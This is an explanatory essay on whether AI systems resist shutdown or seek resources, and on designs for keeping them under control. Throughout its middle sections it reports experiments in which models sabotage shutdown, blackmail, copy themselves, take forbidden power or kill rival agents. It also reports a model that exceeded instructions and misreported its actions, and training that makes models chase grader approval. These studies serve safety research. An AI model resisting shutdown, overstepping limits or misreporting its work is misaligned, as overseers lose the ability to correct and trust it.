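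Neither feature gives a machine much reason to accumulate resources. The waterworks needs a certain number of pumps and enough power to run them. A spare pump might raise its reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent, but each further spare would add less, and even a modest electricity price would soon make another not worth adding. The case for expecting a machine to keep acquiring resources is strongest when its goal is insatiable. A machine that tries to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer. How much this would leave less for humans depends on which resources both need.

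The two dangers can therefore occur separately. The waterworks machine might lock the council out of the control room without taking any extra electricity. A machine told to find as many digits of pi as it can by noon might seize every computer within reach, then let anyone switch it off after noon.

A more ordinary goal than calculating pi can also have all three features. In the 2019 exchange, before Russell brought up the coffee, a commenter named Elliot Olds suggested telling an AI to make as much money as possible in the stock market. That goal has no natural end, it rewards patience, and more money always serves it. Many people would also pay to have a machine pursue it.

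## What language models do when shutdown or scarcity threatens them

Researchers can test part of this argument by giving a language model a task and telling it, before it finishes, that they are about to turn it off. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, ran the best-known of these tests in 2025.

### Palisade's math problems

Each model had to solve a series of basic math problems. After the third, a warning appeared that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. The model had enough access to the computer to interfere with the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered in 9 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3.

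In another version, Palisade added a sentence asking the model to allow the shutdown. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that o3 interfered in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini (also from OpenAI) in 12, and o4-mini in 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer interfered.

One added sentence cut o3's interference by about nine tenths. That is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive, but it fits the reasoning of Russell's coffee robot. Shutdown would have stopped the model from finishing the problems, and until the sentence was added, its instructions gave it no reason not to interfere. The 7 remaining runs are in one way more worrying than the 79, because in those runs the model acted against an instruction that covered exactly this situation.

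*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* recounts that Palisade Research also found models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again, which looks more like a wish to survive. In February 2026, Palisade demonstrated shutdown resistance on a physical robot. As before, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

### Google DeepMind's reinterpretation

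The models may have behaved this way because it was unclear which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through a close copy of Palisade's test and varied the wording.

The team used a stricter measure than Palisade. They counted a model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. A model that first tried to submit the answers it already had failed the test. Gemini complied in 7 percent of 1,000 runs under this measure, whereas Palisade had caught the same model interfering in only 9 of 100 runs. Shutdown figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted.

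Compliance rose to 84 percent when the team told Gemini in advance that a shutdown message might come and that it must obey. In the other 16 percent of runs, the model's written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The team then said explicitly that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Compliance reached 100 percent and stayed there when the team told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same wording also ended all attempts by o3 and o4-mini to avoid shutdown.

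In a final variation, the team returned to the original wording but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time.

A model that never resists shutdown in 1,000 runs might still resist occasionally, but a rate above about 0.3 percent is unlikely in that set-up. Palisade had also tried clearer prompts, but they worked less well, both in its own test and in Google DeepMind's copy of it, so the exact wording matters a great deal.

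### Whether this rules out self-preservation

The DeepMind team accepts that the models might have a mild preference for staying on, but thinks this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one. It sees the results as evidence that unclear instructions could lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

One reader commented under the post that a model could work out that staying on would help it finish a job, and then act on that. The reader objected that this had always been the concern, rather than a survival instinct. Clear wording outweighed this reasoning in the test, but nobody can write instructions in advance against every unwelcome step a model might find useful.

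Another commenter answered that a model might resist shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, or because training had left the model inclined to preserve itself whatever the task. This commenter thought the first tendency explained all the results and the second was possible but unsupported. The critic replied that both involved the same reasoning, since a model would only have to think harder to notice that staying on helps with many tasks.

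In the final variation, Gemini didn't resist once it had submitted its answers, like the coffee robot after its delivery. This counts against survival as a goal in itself, but is what we would expect if survival is a means to finishing the task. Telling the model to put shutdown first has a similar effect, because the math then no longer matters once the warning arrives. In the formula for the coffee robot, V, the value that the robot would lose by being switched off, falls to zero. The experiment therefore can't show what a model would do if it had picked up a goal in training that no prompt could cancel.

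*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* compares Palisade's result with two others and argues that all three show the same tendency. In one, 16 models worked in a simulated company's email system, where they faced replacement and discovered that an executive was having an affair. Most resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar, but the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. In the other, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 a strong goal and let it find messages about its coming replacement. It tried to copy itself and interfere with the new model in about 2 percent of tests. The three results do agree, but researchers designed both of these situations to bring the behavior out, so the rates don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary use.

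### Newer models

One way to avoid the problem of unclear instructions is to check whether a model's answers are consistent. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model judged the same figures twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. If a model favored whichever system it was assigned to be, only its role could explain the change in its answer.

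Thirteen of the 23 models reversed themselves in this way in more than 40 percent of the 1,000 scenarios. Newer models weren't reliably better. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reversed itself in 20.3 percent and its successor, GPT-5.2, in 61.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5 percent.

A model could reverse itself without wanting to survive, just as a lawyer might argue for the seller one week and the buyer the next. The prompts specified which system each model was, so a model that was only playing a part would also reverse itself. The effect of small changes in wording fits this explanation. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B reversed itself in 76.6 percent of scenarios. The rate fell to 67.9 percent when the prompt described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, and to 32.1 percent when the prompt included an instruction to accept replacement. But wording alone does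 not explain the behavior, since the model still reversed itself in almost a third of scenarios after that direct instruction.

A low rate also doesn't guarantee good judgment. When Migliarini and colleagues gave models their real names and the published scores of real rivals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any of them, including some with worse scores. It may defer to whoever proposes a change, which would make it easy to switch off but would also make its advice on whether to do so unreliable.

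The largest recent test asked agents to stop during ordinary programming work rather than role-play. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (October 2026) cut off recordings of this work at various points, inserted a request to stop and recorded what each of seven models did next. They ran 63,000 trials using six wordings, from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the budget was running out. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the real operator.

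OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3 percent of tests on each of the three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model anyone can download, had the highest failure rate, at 11.7 percent on a benchmark of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench. These rates are far below o3's 79 percent, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison, because the models Palisade tested could tamper with the shutdown itself, while these models only had to answer a request.

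Without the signature check, Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from zero to 23 percent, and Qwen's reached 47.5 percent. Some of this may be sensible caution, because anyone could have written those requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid false stop orders in files the agents were reading, Fable 5 obeyed 1 of 32 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. A machine that obeys every stop order is easy for its owner to control, but an intruder can also disable it easily.

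The models mainly gave reasons other than fear for their own existence. On Terminal-Bench, 39 percent of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious and 22 percent put the task first. Others said the task was nearly finished. Kimi K3, another downloadable model, treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Stated reasons can mislead, and on one set of tasks half the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

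Some models did carry on after confirming that the request was genuine. On the set drawn from real programmers' conversations, non-compliance was rare (1.4 percent), but 61 percent of it took this form. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their test would give a perfect score to an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending the request. They did not examine what a model does when another model is at risk. Fortune (2026) reports that all seven models in a separate study acted to keep another model running.

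### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave worse or better if it identifies a situation as a possible test. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini's output often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. This happened in 33 percent of the runs where it failed to comply, and in 89 percent of the failures that followed an advance warning. A model that treats getting past the shutdown as the challenge will resist more than one that takes the message at face value.

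A model that suspects it is being tested could also look safer than it is. Migliarini and colleagues added the words "This is an evaluation" to their prompt. In the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length before answering, the rate of reversals fell from 33.2 to 19.7 percent, which they describe as a response to being tested. But the original rate varied by about 15 points from run to run, so the drop could be chance. In the version without extended reasoning, the rate barely changed.

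The best response so far is to make tests resemble actual use. Biyani and colleagues used two other models as judges to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Transcripts built on benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher, while those built on real programmers' conversations averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 the judges gave to transcripts from actual use. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol complied in all 3,000 of their tests built on these real conversations. That is better evidence than a good score on an obvious test, though the judges' estimates may differ from those of the models being tested.

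### A power grid that hospitals need

Experiments on scarcity test whether models will take what others need. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, built a simulation called DECIDE-SIM in which four copies of the same model must last 13 turns. Each copy uses one unit of power per turn and shuts down permanently when it runs out. It can draw from a shared battery, give power to another copy, or tap a city grid for 10 units at a time. According to the prompt, the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and using it harms people and is forbidden.

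In the scarce version, each copy starts with 10 units and needs 12.5. The battery holds exactly 10, so if each copy draws 2.5, all four survive and nobody touches the grid. In the plentiful version, each starts with 30 units and needs nothing more. Mohammadi and Yavari ran 570 simulations. In 330 of them they tested 11 models as they were, and in the rest they tried ways of improving the models' behavior. These are some of the results for the unmodified models:

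| Model | Grid uses per run, plentiful | Grid uses per run, scarce | Copies surviving, scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |

The worst offenders behaved worse when power was scarce, but scarcity doesn't explain most of what they did. When power was plentiful, the four copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash needed 50 units in total and started with 120, yet they took about 247 more from the grid. Survival requires only a limited amount of power, and these copies kept taking more long after they had enough.

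Poor judgment may be part of the reason. In one log, a copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash with nine turns left wrote that its power was "at 16, which is dangerously low", although 16 units would have lasted to the end. But the hospitals lose the same amount of power whether the model miscalculates its needs or knowingly takes more than it needs.

The models almost never gave each other power. In the scarce version, eight of the 11 made no transfers, and GPT-4o-mini made the most, at 1.6 per run. The failure to split the battery evenly is better evidence of selfishness than the lack of transfers, because an even split would have made transfers unnecessary. Fewer than half the copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku survived, which is roughly what would happen if the first two to reach the battery each took the maximum of 5 units.

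The prompt pushed the models toward some of this behavior by telling each copy that its "primary goal is to survive" and warning it not to get stuck in endless negotiation. The results therefore can't show that models have a survival drive of their own. They show how some models treat people after being given survival as a goal, even when the prompt also spells out the harm and forbids it.

The behavior was also easy to change. When Mohammadi and Yavari added a few lines to the prompt about feeling guilt after using the grid and satisfaction after sharing, Gemini 2.0 Flash's use under scarcity fell from 36.0 to 8.5 per run. Some copies planned to tap the grid anyway and make amends later. Qwen 2.5 72B's use fell from 31.3 to 20.8 when the guilt was in the prompt from the start, and to 6.9 when messages about guilt arrived only after each offense.

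### Two agents and no food

The simulated world in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* is based on Sugarscape, a classic computer model of creatures that gather food on a grid. The prompt doesn't give agents a goal of surviving. It states that an agent without energy dies and lists what agents can do, including sharing energy and killing another agent to take its energy.

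In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and no other energy was available. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. Some GPT-4o agents announced their attacks beforehand: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials.

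These percentages are less precise than they look. All of them are consistent with six trials per model, in which case 83.3 percent is five out of six, and GPT-4o's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to over 99 percent. The attacks also couldn't keep the attacker alive for long. Standing still uses one unit per step, so killing a neighbor with 20 units gives the attacker at most 20 more steps in a world with no food.

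When the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" was added to the prompt, GPT-4o attacked in one of six trials, down from five of six without it. The researchers, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami, take this as a sign that the earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct, since a model merely playing to win should have attacked in a game too. But the model might equally have associated the bare description with stories of desperate survival, and the word "game" with something friendlier. With so few trials, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time, so it is weak evidence for either explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence.

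Another experiment in the same study is evidence against a survival instinct, at least in the stronger models. Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure, placed poison in their path, and warned them that stepping on it would soon kill them. GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100 to 33.3 percent, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Agents that step on lethal poison to finish a task aren't acting to preserve themselves, but the same priority on finishing the task could also explain why o3 interfered with shutdown.

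### Loans, votes and broken promises

The models in these two simulations date from 2025 or earlier. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (August 2026) put agents based on GPT and DeepSeek models in a more complex world where they could earn energy by working. Each of 24 worlds had six agents and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus a little each time it called its model, and dropped out when its energy reached zero. Three cybersecurity puzzles a day offered rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units. Nobody told the agents to trade, lend or help each other.

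In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, agents made 86 gifts or loans of energy. These were small, averaging about 1.6 units, but often well timed. Of the 34 that went to an agent with too little energy to meet its next daily charge, 32 gave it enough. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers.

The agents also competed. In half of the main worlds, they elected a leader to assign the puzzles. These leaders gave themselves a larger share of the puzzles than leaders without real power got when puzzles were assigned by lot. Some candidates promised puzzles in exchange for votes. One won, left its supporter out, and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it."

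Newer models may be more cooperative than those in DECIDE-SIM, but this study can't establish that because its rules were different too. Its agents could work to create new energy and had many days to repay a favor. They also had no attack action, so an agent about to run out of energy could beg, borrow or campaign, but couldn't kill a neighbor.

Zhang and Shang also varied the threat. When they deleted the instruction to survive, agents rescued each other about as often. In four other worlds, energy was only a displayed number, and running out no longer ended an agent's participation. These worlds had 1 transfer and no rescues, compared with 41 transfers and 12 rescues in matching worlds where energy mattered. Contests over who got the puzzles were also more frequent, and agents' longest spells without work were nearly four days longer.

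## Whether machines can be built to keep serving

LeCun's office of supersmart staff depends on the people who build the machines choosing what the machines pursue. The builders have to find a goal that stays good for people even when a very capable machine pursues it, and then give the machine that goal rather than one that only resembles it. LeCun, Russell, Hinton and Bengio have each proposed a design meant to make this manageable.

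### LeCun's planner with guardrails

LeCun calls the planning machines he wants to build objective-driven AI. To plan, such a machine uses what LeCun and Manyika call a world model, a learned program that predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. Every plan must also satisfy guardrails, which are extra conditions such as that nobody gets hurt. The machine checks these conditions before it acts.

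This would be an advantage over today's agents, because a rule against flooding the town does little good if the machine can't predict which actions would cause a flood. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun's view that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous".

But guardrails can prevent only the harms that the world model represents. LeCun's models are designed to leave out details they can't predict, and they leave out more the further ahead they predict, because planning would otherwise be hopeless. Suppose the waterworks machine's model tracks flow and pressure but not lead. If the council tells the machine to cut costs without harming anyone, it could reroute the water through old lead pipes, and the plan would pass every check because the model doesn't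 include lead.

Better search makes this problem worse. Suppose the guardrails wrongly pass one harmful plan in 10,000. A machine that considers 100 harmful plans has a 99 percent chance of rejecting them all, but one that considers a million would let through about 100 on average. If one of those reaches the target more efficiently than any safe plan, the search will choose it. LeCun answered in 2019 that designers would add safeguards as bad effects emerged, which helps with harms that people notice in time.

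### Russell's uncertain machine

Russell would rather not write the goal down at all. His machine tries to do whatever the human wants, but it starts out unsure what that is and treats her behavior as evidence, including any move to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game*. In the model, a robot considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

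Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options are then worth:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- letting an informed human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The last option is best because she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone without the threat of a penalty. Shutdown was a loss for the coffee robot, but when an informed human shuts this robot down, it avoids a loss of 20. It would still have a reason to avoid being disabled by lightning, which is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one.

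Whether the robot defers depends on how sure it is that the action is good and how often the human errs. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, and e the chance that the human makes the wrong call, either blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. Letting her decide is then worth 10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a human who never errs | Human error rate above which it stops asking | What it does instead |
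|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | acts |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | acts |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% | acts |

At 60 percent confidence, the robot defers even to a very poor overseer, and if she is worse than that it merely shuts itself down. At 99 percent, it bypasses an overseer who is wrong one time in 20. At 100 percent, it bypasses an overseer who makes any errors at all. *The Off-Switch Game* proves this last result in general. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that only an uncertain robot will leave the off switch alone when the human is imperfect, in a version where she first signals her preferences.

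Bypassing the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a machine far more capable than any adult might put all of us in the toddler's position. If its 99 percent confidence is justified and its overseer errs 5 percent of the time, people do better on average when it ignores her (9.7) than when it asks (about 9.4), though they have lost control. If the machine is overconfident and the true figure is 60 percent, ignoring her yields −2 on average, while asking would have yielded 5.3.

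Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine becomes less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. A company would therefore be tempted to sell a more confident machine.

The machine must also have no better source of information than the human. If it could find out for itself whether the action was good, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* also cites the researcher Ryan Carey, who warns that a machine that starts with wrong assumptions about people's values or rationality can resist correction even inside this framework.

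Machines will also know things that people don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code written for the old system is worth +3 on that system and −1 on the new one. Code written for the new system is worth +5 on that system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes.

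If the assistant always asks, the user does best by saying yes on the new system and no on the old one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the assistant serves her better by sometimes not asking, even though she is perfectly rational and they have the same goal.

The assistant could solve this problem by telling her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed. But they also find cases where a limited exchange of messages, or giving the human more information, makes the machine defer less. A machine running a national power grid would have far more to pass on than a person could take in.

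### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton accepts that machines will be more intelligent than humans. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He proposed giving machines something like a maternal instinct, though he admitted he didn't know how to do it technically.

This design could work where Russell's fails, because a mother's care for her baby doesn't depend on respect for its judgment. Omohundro worries that machines would protect their goals from modification, but this tendency would also protect their care for us, just as few mothers would take a pill that stopped them loving their children. It would preserve any mistake the developers had made, too. Whether such care could survive competition from less caring machines is a separate question.

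The developers would have to specify whom the machine should treat as its baby. Human mothers generally put their own children ahead of other people's, and a machine equally devoted to one family or one country might take electricity from everyone else. The developers would also have to specify what care involves. A baby can summon its mother by crying, but she decides whether to give it milk or medicine, and she takes scissors away however much it objects. Even if Hinton's design worked perfectly, the machine would be highly aligned and look after people well, but it would be largely out of their control because they couldn't overrule it.

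LeCun responded that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, and named submission to humans and empathy as two guardrails he would build in. These guardrails conflict whenever people ask for something that would hurt them, because empathy is then a reason to refuse, as it is for a good mother whose child asks for something harmful.

### Bengio's predictor

Bengio would avoid giving the most capable machine any goals. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) describes the "Scientist AI" that Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing. It would answer questions truthfully, using transparent reasoning about probabilities, and would not try to please or persuade anyone. V would be zero in the coffee robot's formula, because a machine without goals loses nothing when someone switches it off. Bengio said the work had made him more optimistic "by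 a big margin".

A predictor can't run a waterworks, but it could check the actions of an agent that does. The agent would propose an action, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and a simple program would block the action if the estimate was above a set limit. The limit would need to be strict, because an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, would cause about ten harmful events a day.

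Bengio also has to make sure that training for accuracy doesn't accidentally give the predictor a goal. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail. The predictor might learn to favor such self-fulfilling forecasts if training rewarded it whenever its forecasts came true.

The larger difficulty is that people would have to refrain from turning the predictor into an agent. Anyone could ask it which actions would probably make the most money and have another program carry them out. Together, the two would form an agent with a goal it could never fully satisfy. Bengio said at Davos in 2025 that companies were investing heavily in agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", and he worries that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands.

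### What training has instilled so far

All four designs work only if training produces what the designers intended, whether that is a sense of harm, well-judged doubt, care or honesty. The best evidence on whether training does this comes from language models.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models were among those that resorted to blackmail in the simulated company. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced misbehavior across three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set, in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma, reduced it to about 1 percent.

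That last result is encouraging because training the model on giving advice also improved its behavior when it faced temptation itself, which is a quite different situation. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Further training didn't undo gains of this kind.

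Training directly against blackmail gave less reassuring results. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, so judging it by the blackmail score alone would have led people to think wrongly that the problem was solved.

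Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 originally misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when it was given tools and put in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about AI. It also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behavior was partly tied to the Claude character rather than to the system as a whole.

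Examples of good behavior don't fully determine what a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given the same final alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents. The same problem arose with the water system, which might have learned only to control the reading on its pressure gauge.

For a language model, the equivalent of the gauge is the grader, the person or program that scores its answers in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated what the grader rewards from what anyone else wants. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain programming style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy used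 the style 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap of 50 points would measure how strongly the model favored what graders reward over what the leadership prefers. The gap would be about zero for a model that ignored both.

They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run for capability that included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise also depended heavily on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

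The method seems sound. When Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, trained another model to cheat for reward, its average gap on one style test rose from 33 to 86 points. But o3 dates from 2025, and the versions tested were not the one OpenAI released, so the result shows what this kind of training can do rather than how today's products behave. If this happens in finished models too, it undermines the usual way of checking them, because a model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward it will pass alignment tests. Penalizing its lapses may only teach it more about what graders penalize.

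Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He wrote this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so the better techniques evidently haven't solved this problem. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning. That makes it harder to learn a model's aims by reading what it writes, so his team is working on ways to inspect its internal activity directly.

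Developers sometimes catch the problem. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done. LeCun could fairly count this as people correcting a mistake before it did any damage, but OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies in the world, had set out to build an obedient and honest assistant and learned only through testing that it had failed.

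### Whether LeCun's machines would be different

LeCun can reasonably reply to all of this that his proposed systems are not language models. He himself calls language models intrinsically unsafe, and most of these findings support him. In his design, a person would write down the objective, and the machine would use it whenever it made a plan. The machine would not have to infer the objective from thousands of scored examples, so it would have less opportunity to learn to pursue the grader's approval instead.

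The difficulty returns when engineers have to define the terms in the objective. An engineer can directly specify a limit on water pressure. But to specify that nobody gets hurt, she needs part of the machine to recognize injuries in a predicted state of the world. She would almost certainly have to train that part on examples, and it could learn something that matches injury in the examples but differs from it elsewhere. The planner would then search for actions that satisfy this flawed version of the objective. I think LeCun's design moves the problem of instilling goals to a smaller, more visible part of the machine, where engineers could test it more thoroughly, but doesn't remove it.

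Nobody can yet test this on the kind of machine he has in mind. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, but he told an audience at Brown University that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. Meanwhile, companies are giving more and more work to language models.

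## How humans could lose control to machines that obey

Suppose developers learned to give machines exactly the goals they intended, so that every machine did what its user asked. The waterworks machine would let the council switch it off, and no agent would break into another company's systems unless someone told it to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans as a whole could still lose control without anyone planning it, just as drivers can be stuck in a traffic jam even though each controls her own car.

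Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well today, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think it is at least as important that these institutions can't run without human work and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to take part. We easily overlook this influence because every society so far has depended on human work and thought. If machines did the work instead, people's deliberate influence would weaken too, because a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers.

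### Why institutions have needed people

In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and pay for work makes up about 60 percent. People earn money mostly by making things for other people, and what they buy influences what companies make. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper machines can undercut its rivals, so a manager at a rival company may have to do the same, even if she would prefer that every company kept its staff.

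Wages might fall as a result, but people could lose influence even while they grew richer. If the economy grew tenfold and household spending only doubled, households would live better than before, but their share of spending would fall from 70 to 14 percent. Most production would then serve companies and their machines, perhaps by building data centers for calculations that no human follows. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

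Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Even a dictator needs guards, so he can't treat their families too badly, and a guard can refuse to fire on a crowd. A machine that always obeys its user would not refuse. Its obedience makes it safe for the government that owns it, but removes a protection citizens had against that government. Machines could also draft and interpret laws, which might become so complex that citizens would need another machine's help to use them.

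Culture has depended on people because ideas and customs spread from one person to another. Harmful ideas spread too, but an ideology that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of review notes on the paper, calls it a great point that until now culture could take only forms that kept people productive, and therefore alive. Machines that write, recommend and converse could keep ideas spreading regardless of their effect on people.

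Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and later models trained on them. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, though, and it spread because people found it fascinating. The evidence for the argument about culture is thinner than the evidence for the other two.

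### A government that can do without its citizens

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because those people offer a return on investment, usually through taxes or profits, and because they can affect whether the organization keeps its power.

A government might collect 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from taxes on people's work and spending. Better schools would cost 10 units a year and eventually raise the revenue from these taxes by 15 percent, or 12 units, so they would pay for themselves. If the government still refused to build them, half the population could stop working, which would cost it 40 units.

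Now suppose machines do nearly all the work and also defend the country. The government still collects 100, but 95 comes from the companies that run the machines and only 5 from people. The same schools would bring in 0.75, and the same strike would cost the government 2.5. The government might still build the schools out of kindness or to win an election, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

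If a government has machines that obey it, its citizens have little left to withhold. If they refuse military service, the machines fight without them. If they stop obeying minor laws, which governments now rely largely on people to follow voluntarily, machines can watch every street. A boycott hurts only the companies that still sell to households. People could block the road to a power station, but this works only if the machines can neither clear the road nor do without the station.

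Citizens would still have their votes, but an election decides who governs only because officials, judges and soldiers act on the result. If machines did that work, they would have to take their orders from whoever won. Citizens who once had several protections would then rely mainly on the machines obeying the elected government, and that protection would fail if a small group kept the machines for itself.

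Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse" after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that gets its revenue from oil has less reason to invest in its people. Drago and Laine report that resources supply about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. They suggest that a rise in the corporate tax share toward the levels of the oil states would be a sign that the intelligence curse was taking hold.

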